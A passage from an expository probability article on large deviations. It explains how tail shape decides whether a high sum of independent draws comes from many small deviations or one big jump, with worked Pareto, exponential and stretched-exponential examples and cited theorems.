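If aₙ grows slowly enough, the principle still holds, with a tilt that changes with n. Broniatowski and Cao (2018), in *Light tails*, prove that the distribution of one draw then approaches the tilted distribution with mean aₙ. In *An Abelian theorem with application to the conditional Gibbs principle* (2019), Cao shows that any fixed number of draws also become independent. For a Weibull distribution with tail exp(−xᵏ) and k above 1, Cao's condition is that aₙᵏ/√n tends to zero, so when k = 2 the average must grow more slowly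 than the fourth root of n.

*A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (Biret, Broniatowski and Cao, 2016) requires only that aₙ/(s√n) tends to zero, where s is the standard deviation of a tilted draw. In the Weibull case this means aₙᵏ/n tends to zero, so for k = 2 the average can grow at any rate slower than √n. If aₙ is of the same order as s√n, the density gains an extra Gaussian factor and the product of identical tilted densities is no longer accurate.

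This breakdown is not very drastic, because Biret and colleagues compare densities at fixed values of x, which lie further below where the draws typically fall as aₙ grows. For Gaussian draws, the exact distribution has mean aₙ and variance 1 − 1/n, so it approaches the tilted distribution however fast aₙ grows. In this case, the estimate fails only for draws that remain improbably low.

When the average grows faster, the draws can become almost equal. Broniatowski and Cao (2012) consider densities of the form exp(−g(x)) in *Stretched random walks and the behaviour of their summands*, where g is convex and grows faster than x. They give conditions under which all n draws lie within εₙ of aₙ with probability tending to one. When g(x) is xᵝ up to a constant, the main condition is that n · log aₙ/(aₙ^(β−2) · εₙ²) tends to zero. For β above 2, εₙ can shrink to zero if aₙ grows like a high enough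 power of n. When β = 4, any power above ½ is enough.

Such averages are very rare. For β = 4, the probability that a thousand draws average 32, roughly the square root of their number, is about exp(−10⁹). Exponential draws never cluster in this way, however high the average, because their standard deviation stays as large as their mean.

### What a few huge draws would cost

KL divergence also shows why exponential draws do not reach a high average through rare jumps. If we replace a fraction 1/K of the draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 with draws from the same distribution that exceed K, the mean becomes exactly 2. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.68 nats for K = 10 and 0.94 for K = 100. It approaches 1 nat as K grows, more than three times the 0.307 nats of the tilted distribution. Increasing K reduces the fraction of large draws needed,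 but the negative log of the probability of exceeding K rises by the same factor.

This balance fails for the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x². Occasionally substituting draws above 1,000 can raise its mean from 2 to 3 with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.003 nats per draw. With draws above a million, the divergence is about 0.000006. Making the jumps rarer and larger brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no distribution with mean 3 minimizes it.

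## The single-big-jump principle for heavy tails

Cramér's theorem gives every high average of heavy-tailed draws the same rate, zero, so it cannot rank them. For subexponential distributions there is a simpler and more exact formula. Let S be the sum of n independent draws with mean zero. (If the mean is not zero, subtract it from each draw, and S becomes the excess.) Then for large enough x,

P(S > x) ≈ n · P(X > x)

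Here ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1, whereas in Cramér's theorem only the exponents agree. The chance that at least one of the n draws exceeds x is 1 − (1 − P(X > x))ⁿ, which is also close to n · P(X > x) when x is large. The sum therefore exceeds x about as often as its largest term does, which is the *single-big-jump principle*. Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008) explain in *Large Deviations for Random Walks Under Subexponentiality* that the factor n appears because the one large draw that causes the high sum can occur at any of the n positions.

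Under the formula, higher averages are less likely. If a single draw exceeds a large x with probability x^(−β), the chance that the average of n draws exceeds its mean by c is about n^(1−β) · c^(−β). For β = 3, an excess ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, for any number of draws.

### From two terms to many

A distribution is subexponential if, for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does. Čistyakov (1964), in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables*, proved that for positive draws this condition extends to any number of draws. If S is the sum of n draws, the ratio of P(S > x) to P(X > x) approaches n for every n whenever it approaches 2 for two draws. He wanted the result for branching processes, models of populations whose members reproduce at random.

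For draws that can be negative, the usual definition also requires the distribution to be *long-tailed*, meaning that P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every fixed y. The exponential distribution is not long-tailed, because this ratio is exp(−y) however large x is. If a long-tailed draw exceeds a very large x, it almost certainly exceeds x + y too, and the proofs below depend on this.

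Čistyakov kept n fixed while x grew, and the problem is harder when both grow. Heyde (1967), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Large Deviations*, credits Linnik with the first general results that did not assume a finite exponential moment, although Linnik considered only sums that are approximately Gaussian. Heyde studied power-law draws with infinite variance, whose sums are not approximately Gaussian. He proved that P(S > x) stays within constant factors of n · P(X > x), and thought it plausible that the ratio of the two has a limit.

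S. V. Nagaev and A. V. Nagaev worked mainly on draws with finite variance. In *Some limit theorems for large deviations* (1965), S. V. Nagaev bounded P(S > x) by n · P(X > y) plus a remainder, for any positive y. The remainder contains a factor raised to the power x/y, which is roughly the number of draws of size y needed to reach x. A. V. Nagaev treated stretched exponentials in *Integral limit theorems taking into account large deviations* (1969). In *On a property of sums of independent random variables* (1977), he described a class of distributions for which the principle holds above a threshold that grows with n, and analyzed how the threshold depends on the tail.

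*Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables* (Cline and Hsing, 2022), a manuscript from the 1990s, shows that such a threshold exists for every subexponential distribution. It also proves a converse, that a long-tailed distribution is subexponential if P(S > x) is at most about n · P(X > x) above some threshold.

### One hundred Pareto draws

Suppose we draw 100 values from the Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Each value has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so the total has mean 150 and standard deviation 8.7. We want the probability that the total exceeds 250, which is 100 above its mean.

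If one draw supplies the whole excess, it must exceed 101.5, which is the excess plus the draw's own mean. The chance that a given draw does this is 101.5⁻³, or about one in a million. With 100 draws, the chance that one of them does is 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary variation among the other 99 draws raises this estimate by about 4%.

An excess of 100 is 11.5 standard deviations, so the Gaussian formula gives a probability of about exp(−67), or 10⁻²⁹. Sharing the excess between two draws is also much less likely than a single jump. The chance that both draws exceed 51.5 in at least one of the 4,950 pairs is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 1/360 of the chance that one draw exceeds 101.5.

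For smaller excesses, the Gaussian estimate is not so far off:

| Excess of the total | One jump, 100 · P(X > excess + 1.5) | Gaussian probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.0032 | 0.00027 |
| 50 | 0.00073 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 0.000096 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |

At an excess of 20, the two estimates are equal, and neither is right by itself. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, quote a formula of S. V. Nagaev that adds the two estimates for power laws with β above 2. It holds as n grows, for every excess of at least √n, provided a moment of order slightly above 2 is finite.

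### How large the excess must be

Nagaev's formula shows where the single-jump term takes over. For draws with variance σ², the Gaussian probability is roughly exp(−x²/(2σ²n)). The single-jump term is n · x^(−β), which is about n^(1−β/2) when x is not much larger than √n. Setting the exponents equal gives

x² = σ² · (β − 2) · n · log n

In the Pareto example this gives x = 18.6, close to the 20 at which the two columns of the table agree. Measured in standard deviations of the sum, the threshold is √((β − 2) · log n). For β = 3 this is 2.1 with 100 draws and only 3.7 with a million, so one big jump becomes the likelier cause of a high sum at deviations that are unusual but not extraordinary under the Gaussian formula.

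Berger and colleagues also calculate the probability near the threshold, where a correction involving log log n matters and the two patterns can contribute comparable shares. The principle holds only once x is far enough above the threshold for the Gaussian share to vanish. When β is below 2, the variance is infinite, and every excess much larger than the sum's ordinary fluctuations comes from one jump.

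For subexponential distributions in general, Denisov and colleagues identify two separate conditions on x. Suppose the draws have variance 1.

The *small-steps* condition requires that the sum be unlikely to reach x through many moderate draws. Roughly, x² must exceed −2n · log(n · P(X > x)), the comparison just made for power laws.

The *insensitivity* condition requires that variation in the other n − 1 draws have almost no effect on the probability of the jump. Their total ordinarily varies by about √n, so P(X > x − √n) must be nearly equal to P(X > x).

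Their proof sorts the ways to reach x by how many draws exceed an intermediate level h.

1. If no draw exceeds h, every draw is effectively capped, so the exponential bound behind Cramér's theorem works again. It makes this case negligible when x meets the small-steps condition.
2. The case of two or more draws above h is also negligible, by an argument that uses subexponentiality.
3. If exactly one draw exceeds h, the rest add up to something of order √n, and the large draw must exceed x give or take that amount. By insensitivity, the chance is close to P(X > x) for each of the n positions.

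For power laws, the small-steps condition is stricter than insensitivity, and Denisov and colleagues recover the classical result that the principle holds for all x above √(t · n · log n), for any t greater than β − 2. For the lognormal and the stretched exponential, insensitivity is stricter. The table gives Denisov and colleagues' results for draws with variance 1, and the size of the threshold for 10,000 draws, whose sum has a standard deviation of 100.

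| Shape of the tail | The principle holds when the excess is | Scale for 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/x³ | above √(t · n · log n), for any t above 1 | 300 |
| Lognormal | much larger than √n · log n | 900 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√x) | much larger than n | 10,000 |
| exp(−x/log x) | above exp(s), with s much larger than √n | 3 × 10⁴³ |

For the lognormal, Cline and Hsing had needed an excess much larger than √n · (log n)^1.5. The distribution in the last row is only slightly heavier-tailed than an exponential. It is subexponential, so the principle holds in the limit, but it is guaranteed only for totals so large that no one would ever observe them.

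An average a fixed distance above the mean requires an excess proportional to n. For power laws with finite variance and for the lognormal, this excess is above the threshold once n is large, so the principle applies to any such average. The stretched exponential exp(−√x) is a borderline case. Its draws have mean 2 and variance 20. If 10,000 of them average at least 3, one draw still supplies most of the excess. However, the other draws can noticeably reduce the size of the jump required, and the true probability is about 17 times n · P(X > x). The formula can therefore be inaccurate even when one draw supplies most of the excess. A later section covers the competition between the two patterns for stretched exponentials.

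### The other draws stay ordinary

The principle gives the probability of a high sum. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, describe the draws themselves once the sum is known to be high, as the Gibbs conditioning principle does for light tails. Suppose the draws are subexponential and S exceeds x. Swap the largest draw with the one in the last place. Their theorem is that, as n grows, the joint distribution of the reordered draws approaches that of

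- n − 1 independent draws from the original distribution, followed by
- one further independent draw from the original distribution conditioned to exceed x.

The convergence is in total variation, which means the largest difference between the probabilities the two joint distributions give to any event tends to zero. It is uniform over all x above a threshold. In the cases where the authors know an explicit threshold for the principle, the same threshold can be used here. Before the swap, the large draw is equally likely to be in any position. The result also holds for a fixed number of draws as x grows.

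In the proof, the values of the n − 1 smaller draws are typical if their sum is within a large multiple of its ordinary fluctuations and none of them is close to x. Independent draws are typical with probability near 1. For the total to exceed x, the remaining draw must exceed x minus the sum of the others. Because the distribution is long-tailed, the probability of this is close to P(X > x) for all typical values. Learning that the total is high therefore hardly changes the relative probabilities of typical values.

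To turn this into a bound, take any event A that involves only the smaller draws. By the argument above, the conditional probability of A is at least its original probability minus a small error. The same is true of the event that A does not happen. Since the two conditional probabilities add up to 1, the conditional probability of A cannot be much above its original value either.

In the Pareto example, the theorem implies that the second-largest draw looks like the largest of 99 ordinary draws, with a median of about 5. The largest looks like a Pareto draw conditioned to exceed 101.5, with a median of 128 and a mean of 152. The total therefore overshoots 250 by about 50 on average, compared with about 2 for the exponential draws in the previous section. Armendáriz and Loulakis show that for power laws the overshoot grows in proportion to x. For lighter subexponential tails such as the lognormal,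 it grows more slowly than x and, after rescaling, follows an exponential distribution.

If the total is fixed at exactly x, rather than only required to exceed x, the largest draw must equal x minus the sum of the others, so it is less than x whenever the others sum to more than zero. The n − 1 smaller draws still behave like ordinary draws, provided the distribution is regular enough for the principle to hold on short intervals.

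### How this differs from a collective deviation

With light tails, a high total makes every draw larger on average. Ten draws picked at random from the 100 exponential draws that total 200 would add up to about 20 instead of 10. Ten picked at random from the 100 Pareto draws would look ordinary nine times out of ten, because the one large draw would be among the other 90.

The mean of a single draw does not show this difference. Given an excess above 100, the first Pareto draw has a mean of about 3, twice its usual value, as does the first exponential draw. But the first Pareto draw has its original distribution with probability 0.99, and its higher mean comes from the 1% chance that it is the jump.

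The two cases also differ in KL divergence. Conditioning on an event of probability p gives a joint distribution of the draws whose KL divergence from the original is exactly −log p nats. This is 34 nats for the exponential draws, spread over the whole run, and about 9.2 nats for the Pareto draws. In the Pareto case, requiring a particular draw to exceed 100 would take 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, but any of the 100 draws could be the large one, which reduces the divergence by log 100, or 4.6 nats.

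### How fast the approximation improves

Armendáriz and Loulakis proved convergence without giving a rate. *Quantitative Bounds for Large Deviations of Heavy Tailed Random Variables* (Vogel, 2022) gives error bounds for integer draws with power-law tails. One example is a symmetric distribution where the probability of k is proportional to |k|^(−1−β). For excesses at least proportional to n, Vogel's bound on the relative error of n · P(X > x) shrinks roughly like n^(−3/8) if β = 3 and n^(−1/5) if β = 1.5.

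The bound for the full conditional distribution is weaker. For β = 1.5, the total variation distance shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many draws. The bound contains an unspecified constant and may be far from the true error, so it doesn't give a percentage error for a particular n. It does indicate that Vogel's approximation is reliable for events that remain reasonably likely once the sum is known to be high, but the approximation may be badly wrong for events that are rare even then.

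Vogel also conditions the large draw on exceeding a level slightly below x, because the other draws may be a little above average and supply part of the excess.

### Events that one jump cannot cause

Some rare events need more than one large draw, as when reinsurance caps each of an insurer's claims. If each draw in the Pareto example is capped at 60, the chance of an excess of 100 falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. The excess then most likely comes from two large draws and 98 ordinary ones.

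Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2017), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, give a general rule for power-law tails. They follow the running total of n draws as a path, with both time and height divided by n, and also treat Lévy processes, the continuous-time counterparts of such sums. (For Lévy processes with subexponential jumps, *Uniform Local Asymptotics for Lévy Processes with Subexponential Jumps* (2026) extends the one-jump estimates to the chance of landing in a given interval.) On this scale, ordinary fluctuations shrink to nothing and the path is flat except where a draw of order n makes it jump. Let J be the smallest number of upward jumps with which an otherwise flat path can produce the event. If only upward jumps matter, the probability is of the order of

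(n · P(X > n))^J

For the tail x^(−β), this is n^(−J(β−1)), so each additional jump multiplies the probability by a factor of order n^(−(β−1)). With J = 1, the rule agrees with the single-big-jump principle. The formula omits a constant that depends on the event and may be large. For 100 Pareto draws and J = 2, it gives 10⁻⁸, well below the one-in-a-million probability for capped draws. This is partly because each of the two jumps needs to supply only about half the excess, and a jump half as large is eight times as likely.

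When draws can be very large in either direction, the most likely explanation may combine upward and downward jumps. Suppose the upper tail falls like 1/x³ and the lower tail like 1/x², and the running total of centered draws rises above n and later ends below −n. This requires at least one upward jump, which has probability of order n⁻², and at least one downward jump, of order n⁻¹, so the event has probability of order n⁻³. When several combinations of jumps can produce an event, the most likely are those whose probability falls most slowly with n. Rhee and colleagues also prove that, given the event, the path approaches a random step path with the required number of jumps. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* establishes a related "few-big-jumps principle" for sums of vectors.

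The rule applies only if paths with fewer jumps cannot come arbitrarily close to the event. Under the cap of 60, an excess of 100 qualifies because even the largest single jump leaves a gap of about 40. If the required excess were exactly the most that one capped draw can supply, one jump plus a small favorable fluctuation in the other draws could be enough, and counting jumps would no longer determine the probability.

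## Light-tailed distributions that still produce one big jump

Smith calls distributions whose tails fall exponentially the marginal case. They are all light-tailed, but some still produce a single big jump. Their tails can fall like exp(−x) multiplied by a factor that changes more slowly, and this factor determines which ones do. The rule that light tails produce collective deviations and heavy tails produce single big jumps therefore does not settle this case.

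### The exponential distribution

When two independent draws from the same exponential distribution add up to a given sum, every division of that sum between them is equally likely. An even split is therefore no more or less likely than any particular uneven one, and the larger draw makes up three quarters of the sum on average.

In *A gamma tail statistic and its asymptotics*, Iwashita and Klar (2023) study the gap between two draws as a fraction of their sum. For exponential draws, this fraction averages ½, however large the sum. They prove that among distributions of positive quantities, only the gamma family keeps this average the same for every sum. Up to scale, a gamma density is proportional to x^(α−1) · exp(−x), and α = 1 gives the exponential. The average is about 0.25 for α = 5 and 0.80 for α = 1/5. Gamma draws can therefore be more or less unequal depending on α, but a higher sum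 does not shift them towards either many small deviations or one big jump.

A long run of exponential draws, however, spreads any excess across many draws, because the largest draw's share of the total shrinks towards zero as draws are added. That share averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is 75% for two draws, 29% for ten, 5% for 100 and 0.7% for 1,000. *Condensation and extremes for a fluctuating number of independent random variables* (2020) describes this as an "elastic" response.

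This applies when the terms have the same distribution. If quality were Gaussian and error exponential, the error would account for nearly all of a large excess, as a later section explains.

### A density with a limit on tilting

The density proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴ for x above 1 is light-tailed, because its moment-generating function is finite for every θ up to 1. Its mean is about 1.27.

Tilting by θ changes the density to one proportional to exp(−(1 − θ)x)/x⁴. The mean rises to 1.34 at θ = 0.5 and 1.45 at θ = 0.9. At θ = 1 the exponential factor disappears, leaving 3/x⁴, the density of the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x³ from the previous section, which has a mean of 1.5. For θ above 1, the reweighted density has an infinite total, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. The strongest possible tilt is therefore θ = 1, and no tilt can raise the mean above 1.5.

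The exponential distribution also allows only θ below 1, but its tilted mean, 1/(1 − θ), rises without limit as θ approaches 1, so tilting can produce any positive average. Tilting exp(−x)/x⁴ cannot produce an average of 2, so the Gibbs conditioning principle in its usual form does not apply in that case.

### One hundred draws that must total 200

Tilting does not change the distribution of the draws once their total is fixed. Van Campenhout and Cover's argument for the Gibbs conditioning principle relies on this fact. If 100 draws total 200, the exponential factors in their joint density multiply to exp(−200) whatever the individual values. The light-tailed draws therefore have the same distribution as 100 Pareto draws with that total. Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, show that tilting also makes no difference when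 the draws have different distributions.

One hundred Pareto draws total 150 on average, so a total of 200 is an excess of 50. Berger and colleagues quote a theorem about exact totals of power-law draws. It states that near the threshold between many small deviations and one big jump, the largest draw holds either almost none of the excess or almost all of it. For these 100 draws, the theorem's formula makes the two outcomes about equally likely at an excess in the low twenties. At an excess of 50, the probability of a single big jump is above 99.9%. Two large draws rarely share the excess, as *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) confirms for exact totals.

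So 99 of the draws behave like ordinary Pareto draws with mean 1.5, and one is about 50. Relative to the original light-tailed distribution, this combines many small deviations with one big jump. One hundred draws from the original distribution total about 127 on average, so a total of 200 is 73 above average. About 23 of this comes from a collective shift, which makes a typical draw about 110 times as likely to exceed 5, and the other 50 comes from the jump.

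The ordinary draws shift because each unit they contribute shortens the required jump by one unit, which makes the jump about e times as likely. An ordinary draw of size x therefore raises the probability of the jump by a factor of about exp(x), and weighting the density by exp(x) is the tilt with θ = 1. With two draws, the chance that their sum exceeds a very large value is about 7.7 times the chance for one draw, whereas for a subexponential distribution the ratio is 2. The extra factor of 3.87 is M(1), the average of exp(x) under the original distribution. *Monotonicity and Condensation in Homogeneous Stochastic Particle Systems* (2015) gives the corresponding formula for whole-number values.

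If the total only has to be at least 200, the result hardly changes. The factor exp(−total) makes the probability fall quickly as the total rises, so the total typically exceeds 200 by only about 1. The previous section's Pareto draws, which have no such factor, overshot a threshold of 250 by about 50.

### A rate function that becomes a straight line

Cramér's theorem still holds for averages above 1.5, although no tilt reaches them. The rate function is the largest value of θa − Λ(θ), and for a above 1.5 this expression is still rising when θ reaches its limit of 1. The maximum is therefore at θ = 1, which gives

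I(a) = a − Λ(1) = a − 1.354, for a ≥ 1.5

The rate is 0.146 at a = 1.5, 0.646 at a = 2 and 1.646 at a = 3. Below 1.5, the rate function's curvature is one divided by the variance of a tilted draw. The curvature approaches 4/3 as a rises to 1.5, then drops abruptly to zero, so the function is straight above 1.5. The exponential distribution's rate function, by contrast, never becomes exactly straight.

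The straight part of the rate function comes from the jump. The total can reach na if all but one of the draws average about 1.5, which has probability roughly exp(−0.146n), and the other draw supplies the remaining (a − 1.5)n, which has probability roughly exp(−(a − 1.5)n). Multiplying the two gives exp(−(a − 1.354)n), the same exponent as in Cramér's upper bound. This argument replaces the usual proof of the lower bound, which needs a tilt with mean a.

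The rate is also the greatest lower bound on the KL divergence of distributions with a mean of at least a, but no distribution attains it when a is above 1.5. For a = 2, the bound is 0.646 nats, and the distributions that come closest to it mix the Pareto distribution with a very small fraction of very large draws. The divergence approaches the bound as those draws become rarer and larger.

*Condensation transition in the late-time position of a Run-and-Tumble particle* (Mori, Le Doussal and colleagues, 2021) shows the same transition in a model of a particle that moves in straight runs and changes direction at random between them. For some speed distributions and numbers of dimensions, the rate function has a singularity at a critical distance proportional to the number of runs. Beyond that distance, a single long run typically covers a finite fraction of the total. The probability of travelling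 that far still falls exponentially in the number of runs, so exponential decay alone does not show that a large deviation comes from many small ones.

### Lehtomaa's theorem for two draws

In *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, Lehtomaa (2018) studies how two independent draws with the same density f divide a total d as d grows. The probability density of the first draw's share s is proportional to f(ds) · f(d(1 − s)), so the split depends on the curvature of log f.

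- If log f eventually curves upward (f is *log-convex*), one draw takes nearly the whole total, and each is equally likely to be the one.
- If log f eventually curves downward (f is *log-concave*), each draw takes about half.

Both results also require the density of the share to tend to zero at every share strictly between 0 and ½. This condition is needed because gamma distributions with α below 1 are log-convex, but the share has the same distribution for every total and so never concentrates at the two ends. Lehtomaa gives a test for the condition that covers Weibull and lognormal densities, and checks power laws separately.

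The theorem makes the argument from the first section precise for two terms, because the negative log of a log-convex density is concave. It also shows why light tails do not rule out a jump. For a density proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴, the negative log is x + 4 log x, up to a constant. The linear part adds up to the same amount however the total is divided, so only the concave part, 4 log x, can make one division more likely than another. If two such draws total 200, the joint density is about 6 million times as high at 199 and 1 as at 100 and 100.

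Lehtomaa's example compares the densities proportional to exp(−x − √x) and exp(−x + √x) for x above zero. Both are light-tailed, but the second has the heavier tail. At x = 100 its density is about 80 million times that of the first. Yet a large total comes from a single big jump under the first distribution and is split evenly under the second. Knowing which tail is heavier is therefore not enough to determine the pattern, even when the tails fall at nearly the same rate.

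### Whether a tilt can reach the required average

For many draws, the corrected rule depends on the highest mean that tilting can reach. If some tilt reaches the required average, the draws shift together, as the Gibbs conditioning principle describes. If none does, typical draws follow the strongest possible tilt, and exceptionally large draws, usually just one, make up the rest of the total. The rule also covers heavy-tailed distributions, which allow no positive tilt, so tilting can't raise their mean and any higher average requires a jump.

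Janson (2011), in *Simply generated trees, conditioned Galton–Watson trees, random allocations and condensation*, proves the rule for whole-number values, modeled as the numbers of balls in n boxes. Suppose the average must be λ, but the highest average tilting can reach is ν, which is less than λ. Any fixed number of boxes then behave like independent draws from the most strongly tilted distribution. Such typical boxes hold only about νn balls in total, and the other (λ − ν)n or so are in very full boxes. If the most strongly tilted distribution is a power law, he proves that a single box holds nearly all of these extra balls.

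| Density proportional to | Mean | Highest mean tilting can reach | Two draws with a huge total |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x), x above 0 | 1 | no limit | any division equally likely |
| exp(−x + √x), x above 0 | 1.57 | no limit | equal split |
| exp(−x)/x², x above 1 | 1.48 | no limit | one large draw |
| exp(−x)/x⁴, x above 1 | 1.27 | 1.5 | one large draw |
| exp(−x − √x), x above 0 | 0.65 | 6 | one large draw |
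| 1/x⁴, x above 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | one large draw |

The third row shows that a result for two draws need not hold for many. The strongest tilt of exp(−x)/x² is a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, so weaker tilts can reach any average. When a long run of draws has a fixed average such as 2, all the draws contribute to it, but when two draws have a huge total, one of them makes up most of it. The cases differ because the average of two draws grows without limit as their total does, while the average of the long run stays fixed.

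The limit may also be far above the ordinary mean. Draws from Lehtomaa's jumping distribution average 0.65, but tilting can raise that average to 6. A long run that averages 3 is therefore a collective deviation, and a single jump becomes the main cause only when the average is more than nine times its usual value. In a finite run, the change does not happen exactly at the limit. If one hundred draws from exp(−x)/x⁴ average 1.6, their sum is only 10 more than it would be at the limit, and ordinary variation among the tilted draws can easily produce that difference.

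Log-concave densities on an unbounded range never have such a limit, because tilting can raise their means indefinitely. Cator and Ferrari prove the Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave whole-number draws that need not have the same distribution. Their proof uses Efron's theorem that when the total of log-concave terms is higher, each term tends to be larger. It also requires a technical condition closely related to the variance of the sum growing without limit. Without this condition, the principle can fail even for Gaussian terms. If their variances have a finite sum, learning the total noticeably narrows the distribution of the first term, whereas tilting leaves its variance unchanged.

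When tilting cannot reach the required average, the missing amount can be spread over several draws. Janson constructs an irregular distribution with only widely spaced possible values. Its tilting limit is below 0.2, and the required average is just under 1. For some values of n, two boxes hold n/3 balls each, because no single permitted value can supply the missing amount. For other values of n, no box holds more than a vanishing fraction of the balls.

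*Condensation transition in joint large deviations of linear statistics* (2014) shows that fixing a second sum as well as the total can cause the excess to concentrate in one draw when the draws are light-tailed, and can prevent this when they are heavy-tailed. For example, the square of an exponential draw has the heavy tail exp(−√x), so if 100 exponential draws have an ordinary total but an unusually high sum of squares, the likely explanation is one large draw.

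## Stretched-exponential tails, where the two patterns compete

No tilt can raise the mean of stretched-exponential draws, so a large enough excess must come from a single big jump. But the draws have finite variance, so smaller excesses follow the central limit theorem and come from small deviations across many draws. Power laws with finite variance also switch between these patterns, at an excess of a few standard deviations. Stretched exponentials switch much further out, and at that point one draw accounts for only part of the excess while the others make up the rest.

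Suppose n draws each have variance σ² and a tail like exp(−x^α), with α between 0 and 1, and their sum exceeds its mean by x. If all the draws share the excess, the Gaussian approximation gives a negative log-probability of x²/(2nσ²). If one draw supplies all of it, the negative log-probability is x^α. The first grows faster with x, so a single jump eventually becomes more likely. The two are equal when x^(2−α) = 2nσ², which means that x is of order n^(1/(2−α)).

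For α = ½, this transition scale is n^(2/3). It lies between √n, the size of ordinary fluctuations, and n, the size of the excess needed to raise the average by a fixed amount. As α approaches 1 and the tail becomes nearly exponential, the scale approaches n.

### The three ranges

A. V. Nagaev (1968), in *Local limit theorems taking into account large deviations*, worked out the probabilities on both sides of the transition, and extended the work to the chance of exceeding x in two papers of 1969. Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*, gave shorter proofs for the logarithm of the probability, which has only three ranges:

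- If x is much larger than √n but much smaller than n^(1/(2−α)), the cost is close to x²/(2nσ²).
- If x is much larger than n^(1/(2−α)), the cost is close to x^α, the same as for the largest draw alone to exceed x.
- If x is a fixed multiple of n^(1/(2−α)), the cost is that of the cheapest division of the excess between one draw and all the others.

These results assume a stretched-exponential upper tail and a finite moment of some order above 2. The lower tail can otherwise have any shape.

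For the Gaussian range and the transition, Brosset and colleagues sort the outcomes by how many draws exceed x^(1−α).

1. If no draw does, the exponential bound behind Cramér's theorem works again. It uses a tilt θ of order x/n, so θ times a draw is at most of order x^(2−α)/n, which stays bounded up to the transition scale. The exponential moment then depends, to leading order, only on the mean and variance, which gives the Gaussian cost.
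2. If one draw does, it is independent of the others, so its cost and theirs add. The cheapest division of the excess determines the probability.
3. Two or more such draws do not affect the leading term, because the cost x^α is concave.

Nagaev's theorems estimate the probability itself, not just its logarithm, which requires distinguishing five cases. *Singularity analysis for heavy-tailed random variables* (Ercolani, Jansen and Ueltschi, 2015) recovers all five for whole-number draws by a different method, based on complex analysis.

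### Dividing the excess between one draw and the rest

At the transition, it is convenient to measure everything in units of n^(1/(2−α)). Let the excess be y units and let one draw take z of them, leaving y − z for the others. In these units, both costs are multiples of the same power of n, so the total cost is n^(α/(2−α)) times

F(z) = z^α + (y − z)²/(2σ²)

The most likely value of z is the one between 0 and y that minimizes F. At z = 0 the curve z^α is infinitely steep, so a very small jump always costs more than it saves the other draws. Having no jump is therefore a local minimum for every y. Once y is large enough, F has a second local minimum at a larger z, where the slope is zero:

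αz^(α−1) = (y − z)/σ²

As y increases further, this second minimum falls below the first, and the best z changes discontinuously from zero to a positive value.

At the critical excess, the two minima are equally low. Setting F(z) equal to F(0) and simplifying gives z^(α−1) = (2y − z)/(2σ²). Combining this with the slope condition eliminates both σ² and the power of z, leaving

z/y = 2(1 − α)/(2 − α)

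This is the jump's share of the excess when a jump first becomes the more likely explanation. Substituting back gives the jump's size, z = [2(1 − α)σ²]^(1/(2−α)), and dividing z by the share gives the critical excess. The share depends only on α and is 95% for α = 0.1, two thirds for α = ½ and 18% for α = 0.9, so the jump starts with a smaller share when the tail is closer to exponential.

Armendáriz, Grosskinsky and Loulakis (2009), in *Zero-range condensation at criticality*, proved that the share behaves this way when the total is fixed exactly. They studied the zero-range process, in which particles hop between sites at rates that depend only on the number of particles at the site they leave. In the long run, the numbers of particles at the sites are distributed like independent draws with a fixed total. Below the critical excess, the fullest site holds a vanishing fraction of the excess.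 Just above it, the fraction is 2(1 − α)/(2 − α), and it approaches 1 only when the excess is many times the critical value. Physicists call this change a condensation transition because the large site resembles a droplet forming in a vapor.

Armendáriz and Loulakis's theorem that the draws other than the jump remain ordinary therefore applies only when the excess is larger than this. Just above the critical value, the other draws together contribute much more to the excess than an ordinary fluctuation would, although their average contribution still tends to zero as n grows.

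### One thousand two-sided draws

Smith uses a symmetric example with density ¼ · exp(−√|x|), for which α = ½, the mean is zero and σ² = 120. The formulas give a critical excess of y = 36.5 units, of which the jump accounts for z = 24.3. With 1,000 draws, one unit is 1,000^(2/3) = 100, so the critical excess is about 3,650, or 10.5 standard deviations of the sum. At this point one draw suddenly accounts for about 2,430 of the excess, and the other 999 together account for about 1,220.

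| Excess | Cost if all the draws share it | Lowest cost with a jump | Size of that jump | Jump's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 28.2 | no local minimum | – | – |
| 3,400 | 48.2 | 52.9 | 2,090 | 61% |
| 3,649 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 2,430 | 67% |
| 4,200 | 73.5 | 60.7 | 3,130 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 417 | 98.5 | 9,380 | 94% |

The second local minimum first appears at an excess of about 2,900. Between that value and 3,650, reaching the total with a large jump is possible but less likely than reaching it without one.

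Raising the total past the critical value makes most of the draws more ordinary. Just below it, the draws average about 3.65 above their mean. Just above it, all but one of them average about 1.22 above their mean, and at an excess of 10,000 this falls to 0.62. The largest draw changes in the opposite direction. Armendáriz and colleagues prove that below the critical excess it has, in the limit, the same distribution as in an ordinary sample, where the largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 80. (With only 1,000 draws, the collective shift still makes it noticeably larger than that.)

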